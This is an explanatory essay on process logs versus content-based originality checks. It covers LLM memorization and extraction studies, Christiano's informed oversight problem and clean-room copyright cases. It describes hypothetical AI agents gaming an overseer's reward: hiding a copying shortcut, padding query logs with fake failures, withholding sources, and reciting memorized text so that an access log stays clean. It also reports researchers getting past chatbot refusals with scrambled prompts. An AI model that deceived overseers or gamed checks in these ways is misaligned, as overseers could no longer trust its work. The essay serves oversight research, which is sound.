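# Process logging and provenance records as substitutes for content-based originality checks

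## Originality checks, process records and memorized sources

An originality check is an attempt to establish whether the maker of a work copied it from an earlier one. Teachers run such checks on essays, editors on manuscripts, and courts on novels and software. Most are content-based, meaning the examiner looks for overlap between the finished work and earlier ones. A process record instead provides evidence of how the work was made, such as a list of the files its maker opened, a transcript of the process, or a signed statement about the conditions in which it took place.

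Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, complicate both kinds of evidence. An LLM is trained to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and can then write essays, code and proofs on request. It can copy from a document someone gives it, and also from memory, since parts of the training collection can be recovered from the model itself.

People use the word "original" to claim that a work was not copied, that it is new to the world, or that it is lawful. A work made without copying is an independent creation, even if it resembles an earlier one. To be new to the world, it must also differ from everything that existed before it. If two mathematicians independently find the same proof thirty years apart, the later proof is an independent creation but is not new. Whether a work is lawful depends on the right in question. Anyone may copy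 a novel whose copyright has expired, while an inventor who has never heard of an earlier patent can still infringe it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* that patent law requires novelty, copyright requires originality and trademark law requires distinctiveness, and that the thresholds differ.

Courts have not settled whether generative AI infringes copyright, and more than one hundred pending lawsuits assert that it does, according to Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*. They expect courts to treat a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, as a copy of a work only where the work is straightforward to extract. (Lemley has previously represented defendants in some of these cases, as the article discloses.) Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, report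 two American judgments that training can be fair use, within limits, and a German ruling, under appeal when they wrote, that both the text stored in a model and the text it outputs can infringe. A process record helps determine whether a work was copied, but it is only one of several inputs to the legal question. It has almost no bearing on novelty, because someone with no access to sources can reinvent a known proof.

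### What a comparison can settle

Comparing texts is better at establishing copying than at ruling it out. If an essay shares three pages word for word with an earlier article, copying is close to certain, though the examiner must still rule out a third text that both drew on. If the comparison finds nothing, she knows only that her tool recognised no source in the collection she searched. To rule out copying this way, she would have to search every possible source, including deleted web pages, private code and books in other languages. Mukherjee and Chang add that a generative model has an effectively unlimited range of outputs, so nobody can compare all of them with all earlier works. They propose a statistical test of whether two bodies of work differ as wholes. The test often needs only a handful of samples, but it applies to a model's output as a whole and cannot show that a single essay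 is original.

Similarity tools mostly work by matching short pieces of text or code. Winnowing, the algorithm behind the plagiarism detector MOSS, is typical. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*. The program strips comments and whitespace from a piece of code, cuts the rest into overlapping runs of characters (five characters each, in their configuration) and turns each run into a number called a hash. It then slides a window over the sequence of hashes, four at a time, and keeps the smallest hash in each window as a fingerprint. Two files that share a stretch of at least eight characters will have at least one fingerprint in common. Their similarity score is the number of fingerprints they share divided by the number of distinct fingerprints in the two files together. Other tools match tokens,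 which are words or pieces of words, or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together.

Rewording defeats most of these checks. Mukherjee and Chang observe that a model's paraphrase of a protected work counts as novel under any measure of verbatim overlap. Software researchers sort copied code by how much it differs from its source: exact copies, copies with the variables renamed, copies with statements added or changed, and fragments that do the same job in different syntax. Gurioli and colleagues built their search tool for exact and renamed copies only, because a more heavily altered fragment may be a transformation of one source or a generalisation over many, so there may be no single correct source to find. Better engineering would not remove that difficulty, because the text of a thoroughly reworked output may not contain enough information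 to identify its source.

### Process records and the ways a work can come to resemble another

The simplest process record is an access log, a list of the files, pages and tool results that a model opened during a run. If a source is on the list, the model could have copied from it. A source's absence shows that the model did not read it during that run only if the log is complete, which depends on whoever keeps it.

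Other arrangements block access to the source from the start. In a clean room, the people writing the new work never see the old one. A sandbox is a computing environment that limits what a program can reach, for instance by cutting off the internet. An overseer who uses a sandbox has less need for a list of what the model opened, but has to trust whoever built the sandbox and know what was in it at the start.

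An attestation is a statement, signed by a device or an organisation, that a process ran in a particular way. The signature shows who vouches for the statement and makes later tampering detectable, but the statement can still be false. A training record is evidence of which data a developer used to train a model and which data it left out. These events may have happened months or years before the run in dispute.

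The value of an originality check or a process record depends on how a resemblance could have arisen, and there are three ways. Run-time access means that the source was in the model's prompt, files or search results while it produced the output. Training exposure means that the source, or a work derived from it, was in the model's training data. The model may then reproduce it through memorization, the ability to reproduce parts of the training data from the weights alone. The third is coincidence or common stock, meaning material that many works share. Two programs that parse dates will have similar loops whoever writes them, and thousands of files open with the same licence. These categories can overlap. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) lists software licences, code scaffolds and publishers' front matter among the passages that one model, Comma, repeated from its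 training data. Such passages are both memorized text and common stock.

A process record can rule out only the kind of copying it monitors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model produces 100 outputs, of which 12 are copied from sources it looked up, 5 are copied from memory, and 83 are independent. If we assume for simplicity that the model copied from every source it opened, an overseer with a perfect access log can discard exactly those 12. This is a real improvement, since it reduces the share of copies from 17% to 5.7% (5 of the remaining 88), but the log can't be used to distinguish the 5 outputs copied from memory from the 83 independent ones.

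If the invented mix is changed to 2 look-ups and 15 copies from memory, the same perfect log leaves 15 copies among 98 outputs, or 15.3%. A clean log now gives much less assurance, even though the log is as good as before. Judging how much assurance it gives therefore requires some idea of how much the model can reproduce from memory.

### How models memorize, and how researchers measure it

Developers train an LLM by adjusting its weights to reduce its error in predicting the next token across the training data. Learning English grammar reduces that error, and so does storing a particular paragraph. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) reports that studies have measured more memorization of duplicated passages and of rare or unique ones, in larger models, and with longer prompts. In Pythia-1B, a small research model with published training checkpoints, much of the memorization happened early in training,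 according to *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026).

The preprint of *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* reports that earlier estimates of the share of training sequences that models memorize range from 0.1% to 10%. Such averages are little help to someone worried about one particular source. In *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 200 books individually in models whose weights anyone can download, and found that the amount memorized varied greatly with the model, its size and the book.

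Researchers usually measure memorization by extraction. They take 100 tokens from the training data, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with the other 50 verbatim. If it does, the text must be in the weights, because, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) argues, it could not have come from anywhere else. The test uses 50 tokens, about 37 words, because a capable model can guess short continuations of texts it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training corpus, the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. With continuations of 10 tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the passages it had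 trained on, against a false-positive rate of 1.84%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was not evidence of memorization. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

A model can also hold text that it will practically never produce. The same team compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later novel by the same author that cannot have been in Llama 3.1 70B's training data. By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of the older book, but it would produce only 12.3% verbatim within 100,000 attempts. If a passage has probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The least likely passages that still counted as memorized had probabilities far below 10^−18, and at p = 10^−21 a 95% chance takes about 3 × 10^21 attempts. A failed extraction is therefore poor evidence that the source is missing from the weights, although text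 that improbable is of little practical concern, at least under the researchers' prompt.

Commercial chatbots add refusals and output filters, so results from downloadable models need not carry over to them. Ahmed and colleagues tested four deployed models between mid-August and mid-September 2025, on thirteen books. They gave each model the first sentence or so of a book with an instruction to continue it verbatim. If the reply was close enough to the true text, they kept asking the model to continue and supplied nothing more from the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 the researchers resubmitted the instruction with scrambled spelling and word order, up to 10,000 times, until a version got through. They counted only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words, in the book's own order. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* the best runs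 gave these results:

| Model | Scrambled prompts needed | Share of book recovered | Longest block (words) | Cost of the continuation phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The settings differed from model to model, so the table is not a ranking. It also shows the more striking results. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open model was already known to have memorized heavily, and even so most runs on the copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Extraction failed at the first step with all four models for a 2012 romance novel and for the control, a novel published in July 2025, after their training cutoffs. The study shows that deployed models held some famous books almost whole, and that two of the models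 would recite long stretches to anyone who asked. Because the researchers asked for the books' text, their test does not measure how often a model copies from memory when asked for something original.

A later paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), made a stronger claim, reporting that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book after fine-tuning (further training) on other books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, rejects that figure. The measure counted matches as short as five words, and every prompt contained a detailed summary of the passage, about half its length and often including phrases from the book. A model could piece together a match from words in the prompt, so the measure could mistake run-time access for training exposure. After fine-tuning on synthetic stories instead of real books, one model still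 scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, which *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* described as near zero. That paper also lacks the obvious control, running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training. Cooper accepts its longest passages, of up to about 460 words, as genuine extraction. He is also a co-author of the book studies and the Wikipedia test above, so he is defending his own methods, but anyone can check the objection against the published code.

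All these tests compare wording, but code can keep its logic while every line changes. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of copying. The researchers prompted four open models with the opening line of a function from the training data and the code just before it. A coding agent then ran the original function and the model's version on a set of test inputs, normally ten, and the researchers counted a match when at least 80% of the results agreed. To separate memory from skill, they also required that a reference model, usually an earlier checkpoint from before training on that data, fail the same test. For between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions, the model's version met both conditions but differed enough from the original that a text comparison would miss it. For the largest model, OLMo-3-32B, text comparison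 missed 92.2% of the functions that running the code had flagged.

The control is imperfect because the later model had also trained on much other code and may partly have become better at programming. But skill is a poor explanation for some cases. One training function contained fixed values for particular cities. OLMo-3-32B reproduced the same logic in completely restructured code, and 80% of its outputs matched the original function's, while none of the reference model's did. The text-overlap score was 0.26, far below the researchers' threshold of 0.75 for a near-verbatim copy. An access log of that run would have listed only the prompt.

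## Christiano's example of an AI that writes critical essays

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published a blog post about training an AI when the grader cannot see how it did the work. He called this the informed oversight problem, and one of his examples was an AI that writes critical essays. The essays are supposed to be original, but the AI can draw on a library, and a copied essay may look as good as an original one.

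An agent, A, receives a task x and produces an output y. An overseer, B, looks at both and gives a reward, and a training procedure searches for the version of A that earns the most reward. B wants A to score as high as possible on B's own standard, U(x, y), which in the essay example is high for a good original analysis and low for a copied one. William Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, a response to Christiano's post, describes the library as so large that B can look at only a small fraction of it when calculating the reward.

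Arbital's wiki entry *Informed oversight*, last edited by the user jessicat in March 2016, states that B's reward must be an efficient estimate of U relative to A, which roughly means that A cannot predict and exploit the errors in it. B may fail to meet this condition even if it is much more capable than A, because A may have had thoughts while producing y that B never had. For example, an overseer who could write a better essay than A's still doesn't know which of a million books A consulted.

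If B gave a low score to every essay whose originality it couldn't confirm, nearly all essays would score badly, including the good ones, because B can confirm the originality of hardly any. Training would then get little useful signal. The few essays that scored well would be those whose originality is easy to recognise, such as an essay on last week's changes to a bus timetable, which is probably original but isn't what B wanted.

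### The oracle model

Christiano also gave a toy version of the problem, in which the copying can be worked out exactly. A and B can both query an oracle O, a function they cannot look inside, by submitting a string of bits and getting a string back. The resources a strategy uses are measured by the number of queries it makes.

A receives a string x and must find a string y such that O(y) begins with x. If O looks random, the only honest method is trial and error. Each candidate succeeds with probability 2^−|x|, where |x| is the length of x in bits, so the search takes about 2^|x| queries, or about a million for a 20-bit x and a trillion for a 40-bit one.

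Now suppose that O looks random but has one hidden regularity. For any string z, O(O(zxx)) begins with x, where zxx is z followed by two copies of x. An agent that has learned this regularity can submit y = O(zxx) after a single query. B tests y by querying O(y), finds that the result begins with x, and gives full reward.

The shortcut corresponds to copying an essay from the library. B does not want it, but nothing in y reveals it, since O(zxx) looks like any other string. To find the shortcut from y alone, B would have to guess z. If z is 60 bits long, there are about 10^18 possibilities, so an overseer with a thousand times A's query budget would still have almost no chance of finding it.

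A complete list of A's queries solves the problem. After an honest search, the list holds a long run of failed candidates and then y. After the shortcut, it contains zxx, and B can find the query that returned y by repeating the listed ones. This takes no more queries than A made, so a stronger overseer can do it. But if A can leave out zxx and add a million random strings as supposed failures, the record of a cheat looks the same as that of an honest search. B therefore has to trust whatever produces the list, which should not be A.

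### When the wanted property is the absence of a history

The Arbital entry has an even simpler example, which uses a one-way function O, such as SHA-256. SHA-256 turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Anyone can compute the output from the input, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from the output. B wants a string y that is not equal to O(111x) for any short string x. A is supposed to pick y at random.

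Suppose x is 100 bits long. Then at most 2^100 of the 2^256 possible strings are forbidden, so a randomly chosen y is forbidden with probability at most 2^−156, and an honest agent will in practice never produce a forbidden string by accident. A dishonest agent can produce one by choosing x, putting 111 in front of it and hashing once. B sees only 256 random-looking bits, so it would have to try up to 2^100 inputs to tell which agent it is dealing with.

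B wants y not to have been made in a particular way. A comment on the entry points out that the evidence is asymmetric, because x is a short proof that y is forbidden, but there is no short proof that y is acceptable. With the hash, the only useful evidence A could reveal would therefore count against it. The entry also has cases where the good outcome is the provable one. For instance, A hands in part of a solved Sudoku, and B cannot tell whether it belongs to a full solution. A can settle the matter by showing the rest, and it is easy to reward A for doing so.

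As with the hash, someone can prove that A copied an essay by producing the book it came from, but no single document can prove that A didn't copy. An essay usually contains more traces of its source than a hash does, but heavy paraphrase removes most of them.

In the hash case, B can solve the problem without seeing A's thinking by making A generate the string in a provably random way. For example, A can commit to a string and then combine it, bit by bit, with random bits that B chooses afterwards. The result is random whatever A did. Christiano mentions this kind of solution but doubts that it extends to problems much different from this one. It clearly doesn't extend to essays, because an essay can't be written by choosing bits at random.

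### Looking inside A, or asking it

The general solution would be for B to see A's thought process as well as its output, so that B could use everything A used. The Arbital entry's objection is that B would need to understand something about how A's mind is built, and Christiano had the same worry about his list of queries. In the toy model, a query is a separate event that an observer can record, but in a neural network, drawing on a remembered book is part of the same arithmetic as everything else the network does. No step is marked as a query, so someone who recorded every number in the computation would still have to work out which ones amounted to consulting a source.

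Christiano was more hopeful about sources that stay outside the network. If an agent reads from an external memory, or uses an attention mechanism that shows which parts of its input it is using, the overseer can check what it looked at. He made this point about an AI producing original art, where the overseer may be unable to judge a painting without knowing which works inspired it. He added that if the weights had memorized properties of particular artworks, the overseer would need new techniques to extract that information.

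A model's hidden knowledge can concern things other than copying. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a model trained to predict what cameras will show. The model may contain information that someone has tampered with the cameras, even though the footage looks fine to the people relying on it. An overseer faces much the same difficulty with an essay that gives no sign of its source.

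Checking originality would be much easier if A named its sources. Christiano raised the possibility of having A submit an explanation with its work and rewarding A with B's score plus a bonus for how informative the explanation is. For essays, the explanation would be a list of references. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that when a good explanation would lower B's opinion of the work, A does better by either withholding the explanation or choosing work that is easy to explain but not good.

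An invented example shows that changing the size of the bonus does not help. Suppose A can write an original essay worth 8 points, with no particular source to report, or stitch together a derivative essay from five books. The derivative essay earns 10 points if B takes it for original and 0 if B knows where it came from. Each source that A usefully reveals earns a bonus of r points. A then has three options:

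| What A hands in | Reward | If r = 1 | If r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original essay | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Derivative essay, sources left out | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Derivative essay, all five sources listed | 5r | 5 | 15 |

If the bonus is below 2 points, A does best to copy and leave out the references, but above 2 points it does best to copy as much as possible and list everything. Writing an original essay is never the best option, because it leaves A so little to disclose. The comment on the Arbital entry makes the same objection more generally, that an agent rewarded for information will choose actions that are rich in information if it can choose its own actions.

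Saunders's remedy is to reward each revelation only once. B scores the essay before reading A's explanation, but uses everything it has learned from earlier explanations, and the bonus covers only information that is new to B. When A first finds a way to disguise copying, its best strategy is to use the trick and explain it, which earns both the score and the bonus. The next time, B can recognize the trick and gives a low score. Because each essay is a separate episode, A has no reason to keep a trick secret for later use.

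This requires explanations that generalise. Learning how A disguises copied passages would help B recognise the method elsewhere, whereas learning only that A copied page 40 of one book is of little use. Saunders concedes that A would be harder to train, because it is rewarded only once for each kind of explanation, and that A may be able to carry out a deception some time before it can explain it. Until then, B cannot detect the deception. The scheme does not address deceptions that have no general explanation.

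### Rare checks with large penalties

*Improbable Oversight* proposes a check meant to work without A's cooperation. B compares the essay with a random set of books from the library and penalizes A if it finds copying. The chance of drawing a book that A copied from may be tiny, so Saunders makes the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. He quotes Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that punishment must increase as it becomes less certain.

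Suppose B detects copying with probability p, and A gains 1 point if B misses it and loses P points if B finds it. The expected reward for copying is (1 − p) − pP, which is negative when P is greater than (1 − p)/p. If the library has a million books and B has time to read a thousand of them, B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reading the one book that A copied, so the penalty must exceed 999 points. If an essay combines passages from two books and B needs both to recognise the copying, the chance falls to about 1 in a million and the penalty must rise to about a million points.

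Saunders applies the same method to the oracle. B guesses a string z and checks whether O(zxx) is what A handed in. If z has 20 bits, the guess is right about once in a million attempts, so with a penalty of a little over a million, A loses on average by taking the shortcut. In both cases B needs a test with a nonzero chance of catching a forbidden output, and it needs to know roughly what that chance is. The method also requires A to take the penalty into account, and this requirement turned out to be its weak point.

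A commenter on *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* objected that a learner will hardly ever receive the penalty. If the chance of drawing useful evidence is below one in a billion, such evidence will probably never come up in training, and the agent will turn out the same as if B had never checked. The commenter also wrote that to estimate an action's average reward to within ε, a learner needs a number of examples equal to the variance of the reward divided by ε².

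If the chance of detection is 1 in 1,000 and the penalty is 999, the variance is also 999, so an agent needs about 100,000 copied essays to learn the value of copying to within 0.1 points. If the chance is one in a billion and the penalty is proportionally larger, it needs about a hundred billion. Even with a detection chance of 1 in 1,000, an agent that copies a thousand times has a 37% chance of never being caught, in which case all its experience suggests that copying is worth a full point.

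Saunders replied that a sufficiently intelligent agent never needs to experience the punishment, because it can calculate the expected value if it understands how B arrives at the reward. He was convinced of this but said he did not know how to state it more rigorously. The commenter answered that a reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards, gets its goals only through training, so training must include the large penalties at some point.

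Saunders then suggested showing the agent ready-made examples of plagiarism with the penalties attached. But the agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of plagiarism in the examples. He also sketched an agent that estimates both the reward and the chance that something is forbidden, and that can ask B about particular cases during training. Such an agent could learn about a penalty it had never received. Saunders proposed trying this design in a toy model and reported no results.

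The penalty also affects honest essays. A cannot read the whole library either, so it may write something that resembles a book it has never seen. In Saunders's example, A must choose between analysing Shakespeare and analysing an obscure blog post. So many people have written about Shakespeare that an accidental match is far more likely, and A will choose the blog post even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable. When A may be breaking a rule without knowing it, the scheme also favours actions whose faults would be hardest to detect.

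Saunders would prefer that A minimise the probability that its essay is forbidden. If B knew the true chance of detection in each case, it could scale the penalty exactly and explicitly choose how much risk of copying to accept for a better essay. He considers it unrealistic to assume B knows this, so he uses a lower estimate of the chance instead. This still deters known copying but removes only some of the excessive caution.

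One commenter pointed out that if A expects a penalty for accidental resemblance that it cannot reliably avoid, it might do better to plagiarize blatantly, because easily detected copying carries the smallest penalty. The answer was that A can always hand in nothing, which is better for it than blatant plagiarism, so the method at least fails safely.

### Watching the library door

In the same exchange, Saunders suggested that B could monitor A's access to the library or read parts of its memory. The commenter thought this mostly led back to Christiano's original approach, with the same doubt about whether B can understand A's internals, though a 1 in 1,000 chance of detection should be somewhat easier to achieve than a 90% chance. In the simplest version of the idea, also from the thread, B reads only the books A consulted, or a random selection of them, if it can be confident of having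 a trace of every one.

An access log of this kind makes B much more likely to detect copying. Suppose A opened 50 of the million books and B has time to read five of those 50. B's chance of reading the copied book is then 1 in 10, up from 1 in 1,000 when B read a thousand of the million, and the penalty only has to exceed 9. By the commenter's formula, A now needs about 900 examples instead of 100,000. If B can read all 50 books, detection is certain, provided that B recognises copying when it has read the source.

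B no longer has to understand A's mind for this, but it has to trust the library. Every book must go through the counter, and A must have no way to alter the log. If A keeps the log itself, the log amounts to a list of references and has the same incentive problem.

However, a check that covers only the books A opened gives A no reason to avoid copying from books it remembers from training. Saunders's original check handles this case better because it draws books from the whole library, regardless of how A came to know them.

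The following table compares the two checks, again with invented numbers. A successful copy earns 1 point, and an original essay earns 0.8 because it is harder for A to write well. The library-wide check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of detection and a penalty of 1,500, while the log-based check has a 1 in 10 chance of detection and a penalty of 20. The remembered book is in the library, but A does not open it.

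| What A does | Expected reward, books drawn from the whole library | Expected reward, books drawn from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Writes an original essay | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Copies a book it opened | −0.50 | −1.10 |
| Copies a book it remembers | −0.50 | 1.00 |

If A manages to learn about the penalty, writing an original essay is its best option under the library-wide check. The log makes copying from an opened book a worse option, but it leaves copying from memory as the best one. Training reinforces whatever earns more reward, so it would favor an essay recited from memory with an empty log, even if A never plans this.

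B could run both checks. That would restore a penalty for copying from memory, but only for remembered works that are also in B's library. The penalty would also be rare, so the commenter's objection would apply again. Another suggestion in the thread was to penalise A only if B finds both a matching book and a place in A's memory trace that shows the copying. This would distinguish copying from accidental resemblance, and in principle it would work for remembered books too. But B would have to recognise the relevant place in the trace, and if it could do that, there would be no informed oversight problem.

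The size of the shift towards memory would depend on how much A has memorized, which varies greatly from book to book. A may have nothing to recite about an obscure novel, in which case the log removes most of the opportunity to copy. An empty log is much weaker evidence of originality for an essay on *Hamlet*, because A could have memorized some of the centuries of published criticism.

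## Human clean rooms and unconscious copying

Software companies had to deal with copying from memory long before language models existed. A company that wants its program to work like a competitor's must reproduce what that program does without copying its code, which the company's own programmers may have seen. One common solution is the two-team clean room, which researchers have since defined mathematically for trained models.

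The first team, in the "dirty room", studies the old program and writes a specification of what the new one must do. The second team, in the clean room, writes code from the specification alone. For example, the specification might describe a function that takes a date and returns the number of days since 1 January 1900, without describing how the original calculates it. IPWatchdog's *Preventing an IP Infection* (2023) recommends that both teams and a monitor sign agreements to follow the written procedure.

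Together, the agreements and the specification record who saw what. LinuxInsider, a technology news site, recommends documenting both the specification and the second team's lack of access to the old program as evidence of independent creation, no matter how similar the two programs are. This evidence matters most when the programs are alike, because otherwise there is little similarity to explain.

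Everything the second team learns about the old program should come through the specification, so a leak is most likely there. If the first team lists the original's internal routines there in their original order, the second team may reproduce the program's structure without seeing its code. An examiner therefore needs to read the specification as well as the signed agreements.

### Access and similarity in US law

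US copyright law does not require a clean room. The copyright owner has to prove copying, but rarely has direct evidence of it, such as a confession. In the appeals court's opinion in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.*, Walker (1992) explains that owners usually prove copying indirectly, by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to the parts that copyright protects. Access means an opportunity to see or copy the work, even if no one used that opportunity. Access without any similarity does not prove copying.

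A clean room is evidence that a company's programmers had no access to the original program. A company that doesn't use one lacks that evidence, but it can still win if its program is different enough or if the similarities have an innocent explanation. Walker points out that programmers generally aim for efficiency and a task may have only a few efficient solutions. An efficient structure shared by two programs may therefore suggest independent creation as much as copying.

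### The rewriting of OSCAR

Computer Associates (CA) sold a program that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes. One component, ADAPTER, translated the scheduler's requests into the form that each of IBM's operating systems required. Altai sold a competing scheduler called ZEKE. In *Computer Associates International Inc. v. Altai Inc*, the trial judge, Pratt (1991), describes how part of ADAPTER ended up in ZEKE.

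In January 1984 Claude Arney, who had worked on ADAPTER, left CA for Altai. He took copies of the source code, in breach of agreements he had signed. James Williams, the friend who had recruited him, knew that ADAPTER existed but had never seen its code. Arney persuaded Williams to put all of ZEKE's operating-system requests into one new component, OSCAR, which Arney wrote in four months. About 30% of OSCAR's code came from ADAPTER.

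Nobody else at Altai knew this until CA sued in August 1988, although Arney had used the ADAPTER code in the office next to Williams's. Williams was in much the same position as the overseer in Christiano's essay example. He could see that OSCAR worked, but he couldn't tell from that where it came from.

After the complaint arrived, Arney admitted the copying. He checked OSCAR against ADAPTER and told Williams which sections he had taken, while Williams avoided looking at ADAPTER himself. Williams then consulted lawyers and organised a rewrite. Altai locked up the ADAPTER code and excluded Arney from the project. Eight programmers who had not worked on OSCAR wrote the replacement sections. Altai denied them access to the old version, OSCAR 3.4, and forbade them to talk to Arney. Williams gave them short descriptions of the services ZEKE needed from the operating system, and parameter lists,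 which set out the information passed into and out of each routine. He worked mainly from ZEKE rather than from Arney's code.

The two opinions give different dates for the end of the rewrite. Pratt says it took about six work-months and was finished in mid-November 1988, while Walker says it took about six months and ended in November 1989. The earlier date is more plausible, because eight people can do six work-months in well under three months, and Altai had delivered the new version, OSCAR 3.5, to all its customers by the end of July 1989.

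In his account of the rewrite, Pratt describes these precautions but mentions no log of what the programmers read or discussed. The evidence about Williams's access was conflicting. CA argued that he had indirect access to ADAPTER through his conversations with Arney, particularly when he drew up the parameter lists. The objection was serious because Williams was in effect writing the specification and had just gone through the copied sections with the one person at Altai who knew ADAPTER. Anything he picked up could have reached the programmers through his lists, even if they followed the rules.

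The judge did not decide whether the barrier had held. He assumed that Altai had access to ADAPTER and asked whether OSCAR 3.5 was substantially similar to it. Randall Davis, a computer scientist at MIT whom the court had appointed as its expert, gave each element of the programs a weight for its importance:

| Element | Davis's weight | Finding on OSCAR 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1,000 | Virtually no lines identical to ADAPTER's |
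| Parameter lists | 100 | CA did not prove substantial similarity |
| Macros (single instructions that start a sequence of operations) | 100 | CA did not prove substantial similarity |
| List of operating-system services | 1 | Considerable overlap, largely dictated by function |
| Organisation chart | Nil | Too simple and obvious to matter |

The parameter lists were the most likely route for a leak through Williams, and Davis could not tell whether Altai had copied them to any significant extent. He asked both sides' experts for more evidence but did not get enough. Because CA had the burden of proof, this uncertainty counted in Altai's favour. Pratt added that, even with the evidence viewed most favourably to CA, only a few lists and macros resembled protected parts of ADAPTER.

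He concluded that OSCAR 3.5 was not a copy. He also found that Altai's staff had acted in good faith, used reasonable means and taken nothing from the ADAPTER code available to them. So the precautions mattered, but the copyright ruling depended mainly on comparing the programs.

Walker upheld that ruling and set out a three-step comparison for the parts of a program other than its literal code. A court first separates the program into levels, from individual instructions up to its overall purpose. At each level it removes ideas, anything dictated by efficiency or outside requirements, and anything already in the public domain. It then compares what remains. The second step removes much of what two independent programmers would be expected to share.

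The history of the rewrite mattered more for CA's other claim, that Altai had misappropriated its trade secrets. The trial judge dismissed this claim because he held that federal copyright law overrode it, and noted that he would otherwise have had to examine the rewriting process in some detail. After a rehearing, the appeals court sent the claim back to him. OSCAR 3.5 could still use confidential methods that Arney had brought from CA even if it contained no protected expression, and Altai knew about the theft by the time of the rewrite. Altai accepted the $364,444 award against it for the old version.

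### A clean room as a control in NEC v. Intel

In a dispute between the chipmakers NEC and Intel, a clean room showed how similar two programs might become without copying. Intel claimed that NEC's V20 and V30 processors infringed its copyright in the microcode (the low-level instructions built into the chips) of the 8086 and 8088. NEC argued, among other things, that hardware constraints had made the similarities unavoidable (Los Angeles Times, 1988). Intel pointed to similar errors in both versions. Hardware constraints are less likely to explain shared errors than shared solutions, since they may leave a programmer with only one workable solution.

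The trade publication Tech Monitor described key testimony about an engineer who received the appropriate hardware but had no access to NEC's or Intel's microcode, and who then wrote a new version. NEC said the result was very similar to Intel's microcode, while Intel saw significant differences.

The new microcode served as a control, like the passages in the memorization tests that were written after a model's training cutoff. It did not record how NEC had developed its chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that NEC's and Intel's versions share 40 of 50 routines. If an engineer who has seen neither version writes 38 of those 40, the hardware probably explains most of the overlap. If the engineer writes only 5 of them, the other 35 still need an explanation.

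In February 1989 Judge William Gray ruled that NEC had not infringed, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Intel Loses Its Copyright Battle Over Chip Codes* (1989). He held that copyright could protect microcode, but that Intel had forfeited its rights by letting copies circulate without a copyright notice. According to Smarter MSP, a trade blog, the court considered the clean-room microcode persuasive evidence that NEC had not infringed.

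The experiment could show that the similarities might have arisen without copying, but not that they had. One engineer is a very small sample, and the two companies disagreed about how similar the result was. But this control did not depend on anyone's account of what NEC's own engineers had seen or remembered.

### "My Sweet Lord"

Altai could lock up a printed copy of ADAPTER, but it's much harder to keep a composer away from a tune he already knows. In a 1976 case, the owner of "He's So Fine", which the Chiffons recorded in 1962, claimed that former Beatle George Harrison had plagiarized it in his 1970 song "My Sweet Lord".

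Owen (1976), in *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd*, compared the songs phrase by phrase. "He's So Fine" consists essentially of a three-note phrase, sol-mi-re, sung four times, followed by a second phrase, sol-la-do-la-do, sung four times. "My Sweet Lord" has the first phrase four times and the second three times, with a passage of about the same length replacing the fourth repetition. The harmonies are identical, and both songs add the same grace note (a short extra note) in the second repetition of the second phrase. Neither phrase was new, but the experts agreed that the pattern was highly unusual, and Harrison's own expert had never come across it elsewhere.

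Harrison gave a detailed account of how he wrote the song. He had slipped away from a press conference in Copenhagen and started playing two guitar chords, singing "Hallelujah" and "Hare Krishna" over them. Other musicians joined in. About a week later the singer Billy Preston recorded the song in London under Harrison's supervision, and the melody took its final form in the studio. Harrison could not say whether he or Preston had come up with the three notes of the first phrase, or how the grace note got into the song.

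Judge Owen accepted that neither man knew he was using "He's So Fine". But Harrison had certainly had the opportunity to hear the song, which had spent five weeks at number one in the United States and seven weeks among the top hits in England. On 1 June 1963 it was at number 12 in the English chart while a Beatles song was at number one. Owen concluded that the combination of notes appealed to Harrison because his subconscious knew it had already worked in a song he did not consciously remember. This was still infringement, because copyright law also covers unconscious copying.

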